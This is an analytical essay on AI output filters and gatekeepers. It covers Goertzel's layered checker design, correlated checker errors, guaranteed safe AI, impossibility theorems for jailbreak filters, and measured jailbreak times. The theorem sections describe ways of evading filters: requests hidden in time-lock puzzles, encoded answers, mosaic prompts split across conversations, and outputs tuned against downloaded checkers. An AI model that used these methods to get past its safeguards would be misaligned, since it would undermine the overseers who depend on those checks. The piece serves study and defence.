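Goertzel's post treats an alarm both as a veto and as one of the inputs that the logic layer combines. If the logic layer can overrule an alarm, a dangerous answer may get through even when one tool detects it. The design makes most sense if the logic layer must treat any answer that raises an alarm as dangerous, and determines only whether this user is entitled to it. A false alarm would then have little effect on a verified user, and most of the errors would affect anonymous users.

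### Strength and confidence

For the logic layer, Goertzel suggests probabilistic logic networks (PLN), part of Hyperon, an AI framework that his own project develops. PLN attaches numbers to each statement, rather than treating it as true or false as ordinary logic does, and calculates the numbers for any conclusions that follow. It also records the chain of inferences, so an auditor can see which facts and rules led to a refusal.

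The simplest form of PLN gives each statement two numbers. The strength is the estimated probability that the statement is true, and the confidence reflects how much evidence the estimate rests on. If n pieces of evidence bear on a statement and m of them support it, the usual definitions are

strength = m / n

confidence = n / (n + k)

where k is a constant that sets how much evidence the system needs before it is fairly sure.

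Suppose a system is assessing the statement "this output is harmless", with k set to 10. For one output, it has 100 pieces of evidence, from test runs to the user's history, and 97 are favourable, so the strength is 0.97 and the confidence is 0.91. For another output, most of the tools failed to finish and the only two results are favourable, so the strength is 1.00 but the confidence is 0.17. A system that kept only the strength would rate the second output as safer. A system that required a strength of at least 0.95 and a confidence of at least 0.8 would release the first output and hold the second.

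Goertzel wants the second number because it separates an output that is probably safe on strong evidence from one that looks safe only because nobody checked. With no evidence, the confidence is zero, and the system can refuse for that reason even if it has found no danger. But the formula assumes that each piece of evidence is new. If five tools miss the same problems and the system counts their results as five separate pieces of evidence, the confidence will be too high.

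### A patch without the exploit

Goertzel's main example resembles the Amazon finding. A user uploads a codebase and asks for a security fix. Suppose the model produces a patch, a regression test to confirm that the flaw is gone and stays gone, and a step-by-step exploit that shows the flaw was real. The static analyser finds that the patch only changes how one function handles its input. In the sandbox, the exploit takes control of the unpatched program, which triggers an alarm.

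The system releases the patch and the test, withholds the exploit, and checks the shortened answer again. A user who also wants the exploit, perhaps to convince a sceptical manager, must first prove that they own the code. This partial answer is better for defenders than a flat refusal.

However, a patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. Anyone who compares the code before and after can see what changed, and an expert can often work out why. The regression test may reveal more, because it usually has to run the program on an input that would have triggered the flaw. An attacker would still have to turn that input into a working exploit, but would no longer have to find the flaw.

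Amazon's researchers got mostly this kind of material from Fable 5. Goertzel's system, as the example describes it, would have withheld the one exploit demonstration and released most of the rest. Officials who objected to the whole finding would probably have objected to that release too.

A stricter policy could demand proof of ownership before releasing even the patch. Goertzel would require this proof for anything that somebody could turn into an exploit, which, read literally, includes most security patches. But much important software is open source, and the volunteers who repair it often don't own it, so the policy would deny patches to them as well as to attackers.

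### The arithmetic of combined checkers

Suppose five checkers each miss 10% of dangerous outputs. If their misses are independent, all five miss the same dangerous output with probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Now suppose 1% of dangerous outputs get past every checker, perhaps because they use a trick nobody anticipated. Each checker still misses 10%, but the five together miss about 1%, a thousand times as many as if their misses were independent.

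Each checker also raises false alarms. If each of the five wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs, independently of the others, the chance that at least one flags a given harmless output is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%.

| Number of checkers | Dangerous outputs missed, if misses are independent | Dangerous outputs missed, if 1% fool every checker | Harmless outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 2.0% |
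| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1.0% | 18.3% |

Checkers after the third mostly add false alarms if some outputs get past every checker. Attackers will also look for those outputs. If an attacker tries 100 different versions of a dangerous output, the chance that at least one gets through is 0.1% when one version in 100,000 gets past all the checkers, and 63% when one in 100 does.

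The monitor that decides which answers to quarantine sets another limit. If it sends 5% of dangerous answers straight to the user, the overall miss rate can't fall below 5%, however good the checkers are. Quarantining every answer would remove this limit, but the 9.6% false alarm rate would then apply to all harmless answers, not only the few that looked risky.

Researchers have measured shared failures mostly on tasks unrelated to security. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models from seven companies judge how sentences relate to each other, for example whether one follows from another. In one set of 1,000 items, all nine were wrong on 51. Had the errors been independent, there would have been fewer than one such item. Kohli converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, r, into an effective number of independent votes:

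effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

With N = 9 and r = 0.391, this gives 2.18. Adding more judges of this kind could never raise the figure above 1/r, or about 2.6. In PLN with k = 10, nine independent results give a confidence of 0.47, but results worth 2.18 votes should give only 0.18.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models on legal questions, gives some support for letting any one checker raise an alarm. The best model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, and a majority vote of all 15 did worse, at 84.3%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote discards a correct answer that only one model gives, whereas under Goertzel's rule, one checker that detects a danger is enough. All 15 models were wrong on the remaining 1.6% of the questions, close to the 1% in the example above.

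The best evidence on jailbreaks specifically comes from *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), which put seven safeguards around two older open models and attacked each safeguard separately. Even without safeguards, two runs of the same attack tended to succeed on the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62, because some harmful requests are easier to get answered. No pair of safeguards had a correlation distinguishable from this level. Shared failures therefore partly reflect the requests themselves, and a more varied set of safeguards may not remove them.

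Most of the protection in the study's main test came from one safeguard, a classifier that cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. A different attack with a thirtieth of the search budget got past it 19% of the time. The full stack of seven safeguards also wrongly refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% predicted from measuring each safeguard separately. The study doesn't test Goertzel's design, because none of the seven was a logic solver or a sandbox that runs the model's code, but it shows that the error rates of separate checkers can be a poor guide to how they perform together.

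### Checkers from one company and from many

To reduce shared failures, Goertzel proposes having different people build the checkers. Anthropic or OpenAI can hire only so many specialists, and Goertzel thinks that checkers trained inside one company will share its blind spots. In an open ecosystem, people who work on blockchain contracts could write the checker for attacks on those contracts, and laboratory scientists could write one for experimental protocols. These groups would use different methods, so their checkers would differ too.

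The evidence supports this only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, as Goertzel would expect, but the difference was only about 2 percentage points on that leaderboard and 7 on another. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even across companies. Using the best available model for each checker might therefore remove some of the diversity that the ecosystem depends on.

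Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, looked at how often two models both accept the same false claim. For models with error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation r between their errors, the rate is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In one test, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation r from 0.36 to 0.26. Two checkers that each miss 10% of cases would then both miss the same 3.3%, down from 4.2% but well above the 1% expected if their misses were independent. The measured benefit was smaller. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another way of reading the models' internal activations. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the accuracy of each checker mattered more than its family.

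These studies compare neural networks with each other. Goertzel's list also includes sandboxes and static analysers, which work so differently from a language model that their errors may be much less correlated. This is the most promising part of the independence claim, but none of these studies tests it. A single company could also build those tools or buy them from outside specialists, so the argument supports using a variety of methods more than it supports openness.

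An open ecosystem would also need a way to find out which of its checkers make the same errors. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial method that doesn't require knowing the right answers. It gives two checkers a statement, such as "this program sends data over the network", and separately gives them its opposite. If both checkers accept both statements, they share at least one error. In tests on factual claims, the method exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. It can't expose a case where both checkers accept the false statement and reject the true one, because each checker's answers are then consistent.

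Openness also helps attackers. An attacker who can download every checker can privately change an output until it passes all of them, and use an account only for the final version. Banning accounts after failed attempts would then achieve very little, because the failures happen on the attacker's own computer. Goertzel concedes that attackers can tune their outputs against their own copy of a neural checker, and relies on measures such as sandboxes, which test what code does when it runs. But some malicious programs do nothing harmful until they detect that they have left a test environment. A developer could publish most of its checkers and keep a few secret, though this would somewhat reduce outside scrutiny.

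### Outputs with no agreed formal meaning

Computer code suits this approach because every instruction has a defined effect. Laboratory protocols are harder to check because the same materials, temperatures and steps might be used to produce a vaccine or to begin making a weapon. A tool could translate a protocol into an accurate list of these, but the list would not show which purpose the protocol serves.

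Persuasive text is even harder to check, since its effect depends on who reads it and what they already believe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses the seemingly simple rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. To apply it formally, a system would need a detailed model of what would happen if somebody followed the advice, and people would still disagree about borderline cases of harm. A developer could instead check something measurable, such as whether the text names a dangerous chemical, but such substitutes tend to fail once somebody deliberately works around them.

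The same limit appears in work on ordinary errors, where nobody is trying to deceive the checker. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes a system that checks generated documents against source data. Exact rules can recognise that two differently written dates are the same and that an identifier is wrong. For whole statements, the system has to use neural measures of similarity instead, and it passes unresolved cases on for interactive correction.

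Goertzel's case is therefore much stronger in software than in biology. Treating everything unclear as a risk would protect against biological misuse, but it would probably block legitimate biologists about as thoroughly as Fable 5 did at launch.

Some harm also arises only when outputs are combined. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two AI agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone, if the capability needs two ingredients and each agent has one. A gate that checks each output separately has the same weakness. Goertzel's logic layer also uses the user's earlier requests, which helps against someone who collects the pieces through one account, but not against someone who gets half of them from another company's model.

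### Faithful translation

The logic layer receives only the formal description, so an error in translation can defeat all the reasoning that follows. If a translator describes a program that deletes backups as one that tidies old files, the logic layer may correctly classify tidying old files as harmless. Since some of the translators are language models, Goertzel's design brings back neural judgment where a mistake is hardest to notice, and an attacker might only need to fool a translator.

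As defences, Goertzel proposes checking that the description covers every part of the output, then rebuilding the output from the description and comparing the two, which should reveal anything the translator left out. For code, the system can also run the program to check that it behaves as described. But if the same model translates in both directions, it may make matching mistakes and reconstruct the output perfectly from a wrong description. Also, no analyser can determine everything an arbitrary program will do, so some harmless code will always be left unresolved.

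*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) describes a prototype for a narrower version of the problem. It checks the actions an AI agent proposes, using a logic solver isolated from the rest of the computer. The prototype never relies on proof logic written by the model, because the model might prove something different from what it was about to do. This works best for actions with a fixed format, such as a payment or a command to delete a file. A long answer in English has much less fixed structure for the solver to check.

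### Delay, cost and missing tests

Goertzel admits that the reasoning takes a lot of computing and would use a part of Hyperon that directs computing effort to where it seems most useful. The translation may take even more. Suppose that five language models, each as large as the one that wrote the answer, each write a description as long as the answer. Checking the answer would then take about five times as much computing as writing it. If 5.5% of traffic went into quarantine, the share that Anthropic's probe passes on for closer inspection, total computing would rise by about 27%. Anthropic's current classifiers add roughly 1%. Smaller translators would need less computing but would probably make more mistakes.

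Users would also have to wait. A chatbot normally shows its answer as the model writes it, but a quarantined answer can't appear until the checks have finished. Half a minute is tolerable for one security patch, but if an agent waits that long at each of 200 risky steps in a task, the checks add an hour and 40 minutes.

Goertzel says that the mechanisms "work right now". That may well be true of the individual parts, since sandboxes and static analysers are ordinary tools, and Hyperon already connects its inference engine to several formal verifiers. But in the post he reports no test of the complete system against attackers, and gives no miss rate or false positive rate. Anthropic's classifiers have faced thousands of hours of paid attacks, and people found ways through them that their designers hadn't foreseen. The resistance of Goertzel's system to jailbreaks remains a prediction until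 somebody attacks it with similar effort.

A fair test would give both designs the same dangerous requests and the same budget, and would count both the harmless outputs each design blocks and the dangerous ones it releases. It should also let the attackers study the checkers first, since Goertzel wants the checkers to be public. Goertzel has invited the leading developers to supply their hardest cases, which would be a reasonable way to start.

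### Guaranteed safe AI

Two years earlier, Dalrymple and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had set out a more demanding version of the idea, which they call guaranteed safe AI. A verifier must approve each output before it reaches the world. The verifier needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. It must then prove that the output meets the specification, or at least give a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

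Goertzel's system produces only an estimate of risk, which may be wrong, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues want a guarantee that outsiders can check. They rank safety specifications from 0 (none) to 7 (a complete account of everything people might want). A rule in plain language that an AI system interprets is at level 2. Goertzel's system, which combines formal logic with neural translators, is probably closest to level 4, where the rule is written in formal logic but neural networks connect its terms to the world.

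The guarantee also depends on the world model. If the model has a 0.1% chance of error at each step, and the verifier proves that a plan is safe for 1,000 steps, the proof supports only about a 37% probability that the plan is safe (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least writes them down where others can dispute them. This is a good argument for openness about assumptions, but the assumptions for biology or persuasion are still hard to write.

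One narrower proposal is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This moves the check from the model's answer to the machine that would carry it out, so it works whichever model the attacker used and however they jailbroke it. The synthesiser would block only the sequences on its list, so a newly designed pathogen could get past it.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started a programme in 2024 to put these ideas into practice. It aimed partly to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers. By May 2026 the programme had changed direction. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement has become less likely and that AI has advanced faster than expected. The programme moved £18 million from training AI models to building verification tools, and now focuses first on cybersecurity.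 Dalrymple, who had directed it, left and turned to a different approach to alignment, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. The programme's change is stronger evidence about the politics of requiring gatekeepers everywhere than about whether a gatekeeper would work for one company's model.

### What proofs about code can do in 2026

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification. Finding the proof may be very hard, but checking it is mechanical, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a checker may need only a few hundred lines of code. A jailbreak has no effect on such a checker. An untrusted model can write both the program and the proof, because the checker rejects a wrong proof however persuasive the model's explanation is.

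The method has worked on real systems. In a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, attackers spent a long time trying to break software with formally verified parts, including seL4, the small core of an operating system. The verified parts held up, even on a manned helicopter. The main obstacle has been the work of proving a system correct, which used to grow steeply with the system's size. Ammann expects AI to change this, since agents now produce in an hour what once took a team of programmers months, and they may be able to write the proofs as well.

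However, these proofs often can't settle whether a model's output should be released. They can show that a patch removes a particular flaw and leaves the program's other behaviour unchanged, which would be valuable to the user in Goertzel's example, but not that the patch is useless to an attacker. A model could in principle also supply a flawless proof that an exploit works, since an exploit is a program that does what its author intended. Whether somebody may have the exploit depends on who they are and whose system they want to test, so even a perfect verifier would need the provenance checks.

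Formal verification may do more to limit the harm from jailbreaks by protecting the software that attackers target. If the software that runs a bank or a power station provably lacks the flaws that attackers usually exploit, a jailbroken model is less useful to someone who wants to break in. ARIA's new focus on cybersecurity follows this reasoning. The benefit doesn't depend on which model the attacker has or whether its developer runs any safeguards.

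This protection has gaps too. Most existing software has no formal specification, and nobody can prove anything about it until someone writes one. A specification can omit the property that matters, and attackers have broken some verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. Ammann argues that as AI does more of the proving, people will most need to examine the specifications and assumptions. The programme is funding tools to help them find mistakes in both.

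## Whether any filter can be complete

In June 2026, many security experts said that no model could be made impossible to jailbreak. CNAS agreed in principle but added that developers can make attacks very hard in practice. Several groups of researchers have tried to prove mathematically that complete protection is impossible. Some theorems concern a model's training, and others concern the filters around it. Each theorem depends on assumptions, some of which fit real systems much better than others.

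### Training that makes a behaviour rare

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. The model gives each text the probability

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

where P₋ is the bad source, P₊ is the good one, and α is the bad source's share before anyone enters a prompt. Wolf and colleagues assume that the bad source behaves badly whatever the prompt, and that the two sources remain distinguishable. More precisely, each further sentence typical of the bad source must multiply the odds in its favour by at least e^β on average, where β is greater than zero.

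Under these assumptions, for any α above zero, some prompt makes the whole model behave almost as badly as the bad source. The proof treats the prompt as evidence about which source is producing the text. Suppose α is one in a million and each sentence multiplies the odds of the bad source by ten. After six sentences the two sources are equally likely, and after nine the bad source has a probability of 99.9%. If further training cut α to one in a billion, the attacker would need only three more sentences. In general, the required length grows with log(1/α)/β, so even a large reduction in α gives little extra protection.

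Other common defences also only force the attacker to write a longer prompt. If the developer generates 1,000 answers and shows the user only the best-behaved one, the attacker in this example needs three more sentences. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the good source, so the attacker has to write more to outweigh them.

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B, a small open model, which began to behave badly after about three sentences, as their formula predicted. They also found some evidence for their conjecture that training on human ratings lowers α, which would make bad behaviour rarer, but raises β, which would make it easier to trigger.

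The theorem does not apply if α is exactly zero, which is one reason to ask whether developers can remove a dangerous skill altogether. The experiments tested attitudes, such as agreeableness and opposition to immigration, and adopting a hostile attitude does not make a model able to write an exploit. Wolf and colleagues produced the prompts using a copy of the model that they had retrained to behave badly, and an attacker can't easily make such a copy of a closed model. The theorem also covers only the model itself. A separate classifier would probably find many of the prompts in the proof easy to recognise, because they consist of text that a well-behaved source would hardly ever produce.

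### More ways to answer harmfully than safely

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) divide a prompt into a concept, which is the information the user wants, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker can change only the wording. For a given harmful concept, they list every answer the model might give and represent the model's probabilities for these answers as a point in a space with many dimensions. The point lies in a "harmful zone" if the total probability of the harmful answers is at least p. They set p low because an attacker can keep asking until the model gives a harmful answer, which takes about 1/p attempts on average.

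They assume that safety training makes harmful answers less likely without eliminating them, and that an attacker can move the point some distance ε towards the harmful zone by rewording the request. There are a great many ways to word a harmful answer but relatively few safe replies, so the harmful zone is large. The key step in the proof is geometric: in a space with so many dimensions, nearly every point outside a large zone is still close to it. The attacker then succeeds with probability at least

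1 − γ(1 − Φ)

Here Φ is roughly the share of the space that is in the harmful zone or within reach of it, and γ measures how strongly training concentrates models in the remaining, safe part. If Φ is 99.9% and training has no such effect (γ = 1), the attacker succeeds at least 99.9% of the time. If γ is 1,000 instead, the theorem's lower limit on the attacker's success rate falls to zero.

Su and colleagues call their theorem "Jailbreak is unavoidable", but jailbreaks are unavoidable only if training hasn't pushed the model deep into the safe part. A model that answers almost every harmful request with the same short refusal could already be there, however many harmful answers are possible in theory. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can move the point, and it doesn't show how to find wording that would do so.

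The analysis led to a modest improvement in training. A common training method penalises a model for moving far from an earlier version of itself, which helps keep the earlier version's harmful answers available. For harmful requests, Su and colleagues instead penalised the model for moving far from the earlier version's response to a safer prompt. On one set of tests, the average success rate of attacks fell from 42% to 37%, while a general helpfulness score fell slightly, from 6.8 to 6.6.

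*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) gives a different argument for a conflict between safety and usefulness. It assumes that the model computes an analytic function, a very smooth function whose values on any small region determine its values everywhere else. If the ideal behaviours on harmful and harmless inputs come from two different analytic functions, no single model can match both exactly, but the argument does not limit how closely a model can approximate both. Real prompts are also made of separate tokens and don't fill a continuous region, and a classifier that cuts off answers above a threshold is not a smooth function.

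### Programs that no filter can judge

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies Rice's theorem, a classical result from 1953, to filters. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does, rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property.

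No filtering algorithm can block every harmful program and pass every harmless one. A program could, for example, carry out a long calculation and do damage only if the calculation finishes. To judge that program correctly, the filter has to determine whether the calculation will ever finish, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every calculation.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers above 2 in order and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or refuted. A test that ran the program for a million steps would find nothing wrong.

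Pérez-Acle asks which facts about programs a machine can confirm from finite evidence, and the answer depends on the rule.

| Rule | Can a machine confirm every violation? | Can it confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these rules, within a fixed time limit | Yes | Yes |

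Running a program for long enough will reveal any forbidden action it takes, but a program that has been harmless so far may still take one at its next step. If the question is only what the program does within a time limit, a checker can always answer it by running the program until the limit. But any checker that is always right needs nearly that long for some programs, so if the limit is a year, checking may take about a year.

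In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) extend the argument from programs to any policy on outputs. They assume that the model can produce every finite text. A perfect filter then exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether any given text breaks the policy. If no such algorithm exists, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, and a filter that never lets a forbidden text through must block infinitely many permitted ones. This is because a filter that made only finitely many mistakes could be fixed with a list of corrections, and the corrected filter would be the algorithm that can't exist.

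But infinitely many mistakes can still be very rare in practice. Amer and colleagues prove that, for any fixed pattern of use, some filter lets nothing forbidden through and blocks permitted answers as rarely as anyone likes. This filter contains a long list of approved answers and blocks everything else. Real models also stop at a maximum length, so they have finitely many possible outputs, and a perfect filter for them always exists, if only as a complete list. Nobody could write that list, because there are 10^5,000 possible answers of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. Knowing that a perfect filter exists therefore doesn't help a developer.

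Some narrower rules can be enforced perfectly. A filter can block every text that contains a phrase from a fixed list. A monitor that can see and stop each action of a running program can enforce a ban on particular actions, although no filter could predict those actions from the code. This favours controlling what AI agents do over judging what they plan to do. Monitoring does not help when a user copies an exploit as text and runs it on a computer the developer does not monitor.

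Pérez-Acle also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the problem comes from programs designed to cause it and rarely from typical ones. This is reassuring for ordinary use but less so for jailbreaks, because jailbreakers choose their requests to defeat the filter.

### Coded answers and harmless parts

Rice's theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory and time, so Glukhov and colleagues add a result that also holds for answers of limited length. They assume that a model can put its answer into any reversible code the user asks for, and that a coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the user can decode it. A filter that checks only the finished answer, without information about which codes the user has, must forbid either everything or nothing. For any forbidden text and any permitted one, some code turns the first into the second, so the filter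 can never rule out that a harmless-looking answer encodes a harmful one.

This result does not contradict the perfect filter that Amer and colleagues find for finite outputs, because the two rely on different definitions of "forbidden". Amer and colleagues fix the set of forbidden texts in advance, while in this result a text may be forbidden for one reader and harmless for another, depending on what each can decode.

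The result is much weaker against a filter that reads both the request and the answer, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, because the user normally has to tell the model in the request which code to use. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result does not cover such filters. The result also requires a model that can apply any code without mistakes, but the disguises Anthropic studied made its model noticeably worse at science questions.

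A more practical problem is that a user can combine harmless answers into something harmful. These attacks, which Glukhov and colleagues call "mosaic prompts", work the same way as the decomposition attacks that Wybitul later described. The user collects the answers in separate conversations, so even a filter that judged every answer correctly would let them through.

Even a filter that allows only two different answers lets somebody receive any text, because the two answers can stand for 0 and 1. At eight bits per character, a 2,000-character page would take 16,000 answers. Almost any limit on the number of requests would make this impractical, but it would do little against an attacker who needed only three or four larger parts.

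The attacker also has to know what to ask for and how to combine the answers. A model that supplies the letters of the alphabet has taught the user nothing, even though every forbidden document is made of them. The danger is greatest when the attacker has a plan but lacks a component, as a competent programmer might. It is smallest when the plan is the hard part. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring, which can take account of more than one answer.

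### A filter weaker than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch et al., 2025) studies a filter that reads prompts before they reach the model. The filter runs much faster than the model, can't inspect the model's internal workings, and must let through nearly all ordinary prompts, which are assumed to vary a good deal. The paper also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These use cryptography to seal a message so that opening it takes a set amount of time, even for somebody with many computers.

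The puzzle they use requires the solver to calculate

r^(2^t) mod n

which means squaring the number r, t times in a row, and keeping only the remainder after division by n. The person who made the puzzle chose n by multiplying two primes, and can use them as a shortcut. Take r = 2, n = 33 and t = 10. Ten squarings give 16. Somebody who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can replace the exponent 2^10, or 1,024, with its remainder after division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, which is 4. They then get 2^4 = 16 at once. With primes hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a fast way to find the shortcut from n alone.

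In the proof, the attacker hides a harmful request in such a puzzle, then encodes the puzzle in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the request, but the filter does not. Without the solution, the filter can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one, so it has to pass both or block both.

The theorem shows that some models can't be protected in this way, but the model in the proof is unusual. It searches every prompt for a hidden puzzle and follows any instructions it finds inside, behaviour that Ball and colleagues admit may be contrived. With an ordinary model, the attacker would have to explain how to find and open the puzzle, and the filter could detect that explanation and block the prompt. They reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until somebody exploited them, and they cite the theft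 of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts in 2016. This history justifies caution, but it does not show that current models have this weakness.

Their theorem about filters on answers applies even if the filter has more computing power than the model, but the proof constructs a new definition of harm along with a new model. Under that definition, an answer is harmful because of a sealed message inside it that no filter can open in a reasonable time. The theorem therefore shows that harm can be impossible to recognise in principle, but it does not show that this is true of exploits or instructions for making weapons.

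The result about prompts implies that a small classifier can be the weak point of a filtering system. In a two-stage system like Anthropic's, the larger classifier never sees an attack that the small one misses. The theorem's assumption would not hold for a filter as capable as the model, but that filter would cost much more to run. Ball and colleagues also ask how the developer would then make sure that the filter itself was trustworthy.

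A filter that can read the model's internal activations has an advantage over one outside the model. The model has to uncover a hidden request to follow it, so a probe that reads the activations may detect the request then without having to decode it separately. The theorems on filtering prompts and answers assume a filter outside the model, so they don't cover such probes, but they don't prove that probes work either. Anthropic's probe is a simple weighted sum of activations, which can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

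*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) discusses a 2025 proof by Christiano and colleagues that some kinds of systems are impossible to defend against a deliberately hidden flaw. The proof requires an attacker who designs the flaw with advanced cryptography, and critics object that ordinary training won't produce such cryptography by accident. The paper suggests that standard safety training could nevertheless play the attacker's role and make a model's harmful tendencies hard to detect. This is still a hypothesis, which the paper tests on one specially designed task.

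### Between the existence of a bypass and its cost

None of these theorems shows how hard it is to jailbreak a commercial model. Wolf and colleagues come closest, because they bound the length of the prompt and describe how to construct it, but only for a small open model without filters. The other proofs either show that a bypass or a mistake exists or depend on a model built for the purpose.

In cryptography, a system can be secure even if successful attacks on it exist, as long as every attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of success. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to language models. It describes security as a game whose rules specify what the attacker may do, such as inspecting the model, tampering with its training data or only sending prompts. A model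 that has jailbreaks could still meet the cryptographic definition of security. Proving that a model meets it would be hard, partly because somebody has to define exactly what counts as winning, and Villa and colleagues concede that no algorithm can define a correct or useful answer for a general-purpose system.

A filter can also refuse whatever it can't analyse, as Goertzel proposes. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, since it forbids only a filter that never allows a harmful program and never refuses a harmless one. Pérez-Acle argues that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none it must refuse, and that it may reject programs in neither group. This is realistic for code, because a programmer whose harmless program is rejected can often simplify it or supply a proof, but it is much less realistic for a biologist's question in plain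 English.

Refusing more requests does not automatically make a model safer. Amer and colleagues point out that a blocked answer might have contained a warning, or the remedy for a danger the policy's writers had not foreseen. They do not claim that any particular filter has blocked such an answer, but the possibility is a reason to count wrongful refusals as a safety problem as well as an inconvenience.

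Developers can also change the conditions that the theorems assume, for example by limiting prompt length. This removes the guarantee that Wolf and colleagues prove only if the limit is very low or α is extremely small. If each sentence multiplies the odds by ten, a model that accepts 1,000 sentences would need an α below 10^−1,000, which is hard to distinguish from removing the behaviour completely.

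Limiting the number of attempts gives more protection. If one random prompt in a trillion worked, an attacker with 10,000 random attempts would have about a one in 100 million chance of success. Real attackers learn from each failure, so the protection depends on how well they search. Checking users also means the filter no longer has to judge a request from its text alone.

These results affect what a government can reasonably demand. Amer and colleagues argue that if a rule forbids a system from ever producing content defined by its meaning or effect, no output filter can satisfy the rule exactly. They recommend that the rule state a tolerated error rate for a given pattern of use and kind of attacker. The rule has to specify the attacker because an average over all traffic can be misleading. Suppose one use in a million comes from an attacker who succeeds 1% of the time and does $10 million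 of damage with each success. Only one use in 100 million is then a successful attack, but the expected damage over a billion uses is $100 million.

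## Whether jailbreaks are becoming harder to find

Testing, rather than theorems, can show how long a skilled attacker needs to break a particular model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of such tests on models released up to October 2025. The testers found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they attacked, but took much longer on some of the newer ones.

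The clearest comparison is between two leading systems released six months apart. On the older one, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known technique that got answers to requests about biological misuse. On the newer one, the testers had to invent a universal jailbreak, which took more than seven hours. The two attacks worked about equally well. The institute expects a novice would need far longer than its staff.

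These are single measurements, and luck affects how quickly anyone finds a jailbreak. If the chance of success is the same in every minute of work and the average time is seven hours, one search in ten will succeed within about 45 minutes and another one in ten will take more than 16 hours. Even so, if the two systems were equally hard to break, the newer one would take at least 42 times as long only about 2% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. A difference between six hours and seven would be almost no evidence of improvement.

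### Biology and everything else

Developers have improved their safeguards much more in some subjects than in others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies (2025) described a model that took the testers about five hours to break for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The developers had built extra protection for a narrow set of biological requests. A company can therefore truthfully report strong safeguards in one subject while users still easily get the same model to produce harmful content in others.

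Biology may also be easier to guard because fewer people have a harmless reason to ask the dangerous questions. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things, so a strict filter blocks more legitimate requests. OpenAI's own test results fit this explanation. Its system card for GPT-5.6 reports that its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk examples in a biology test set and 80.6% in a cybersecurity set.

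How hard a model is to break varies nearly as much by developer as by subject. Davies said that some recent models took around 30 minutes to break, while others from different companies took around five hours. More intelligent models were not much harder to break in a public competition that the institute ran with Gray Swan, where scores on a hard science test explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. A more capable model can even be easier to break if it understands a language or code that the weaker model monitoring it does not. The institute attributes most of the progress to the money and effort that companies put into safeguards.

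### Cyber jailbreaks in 2026

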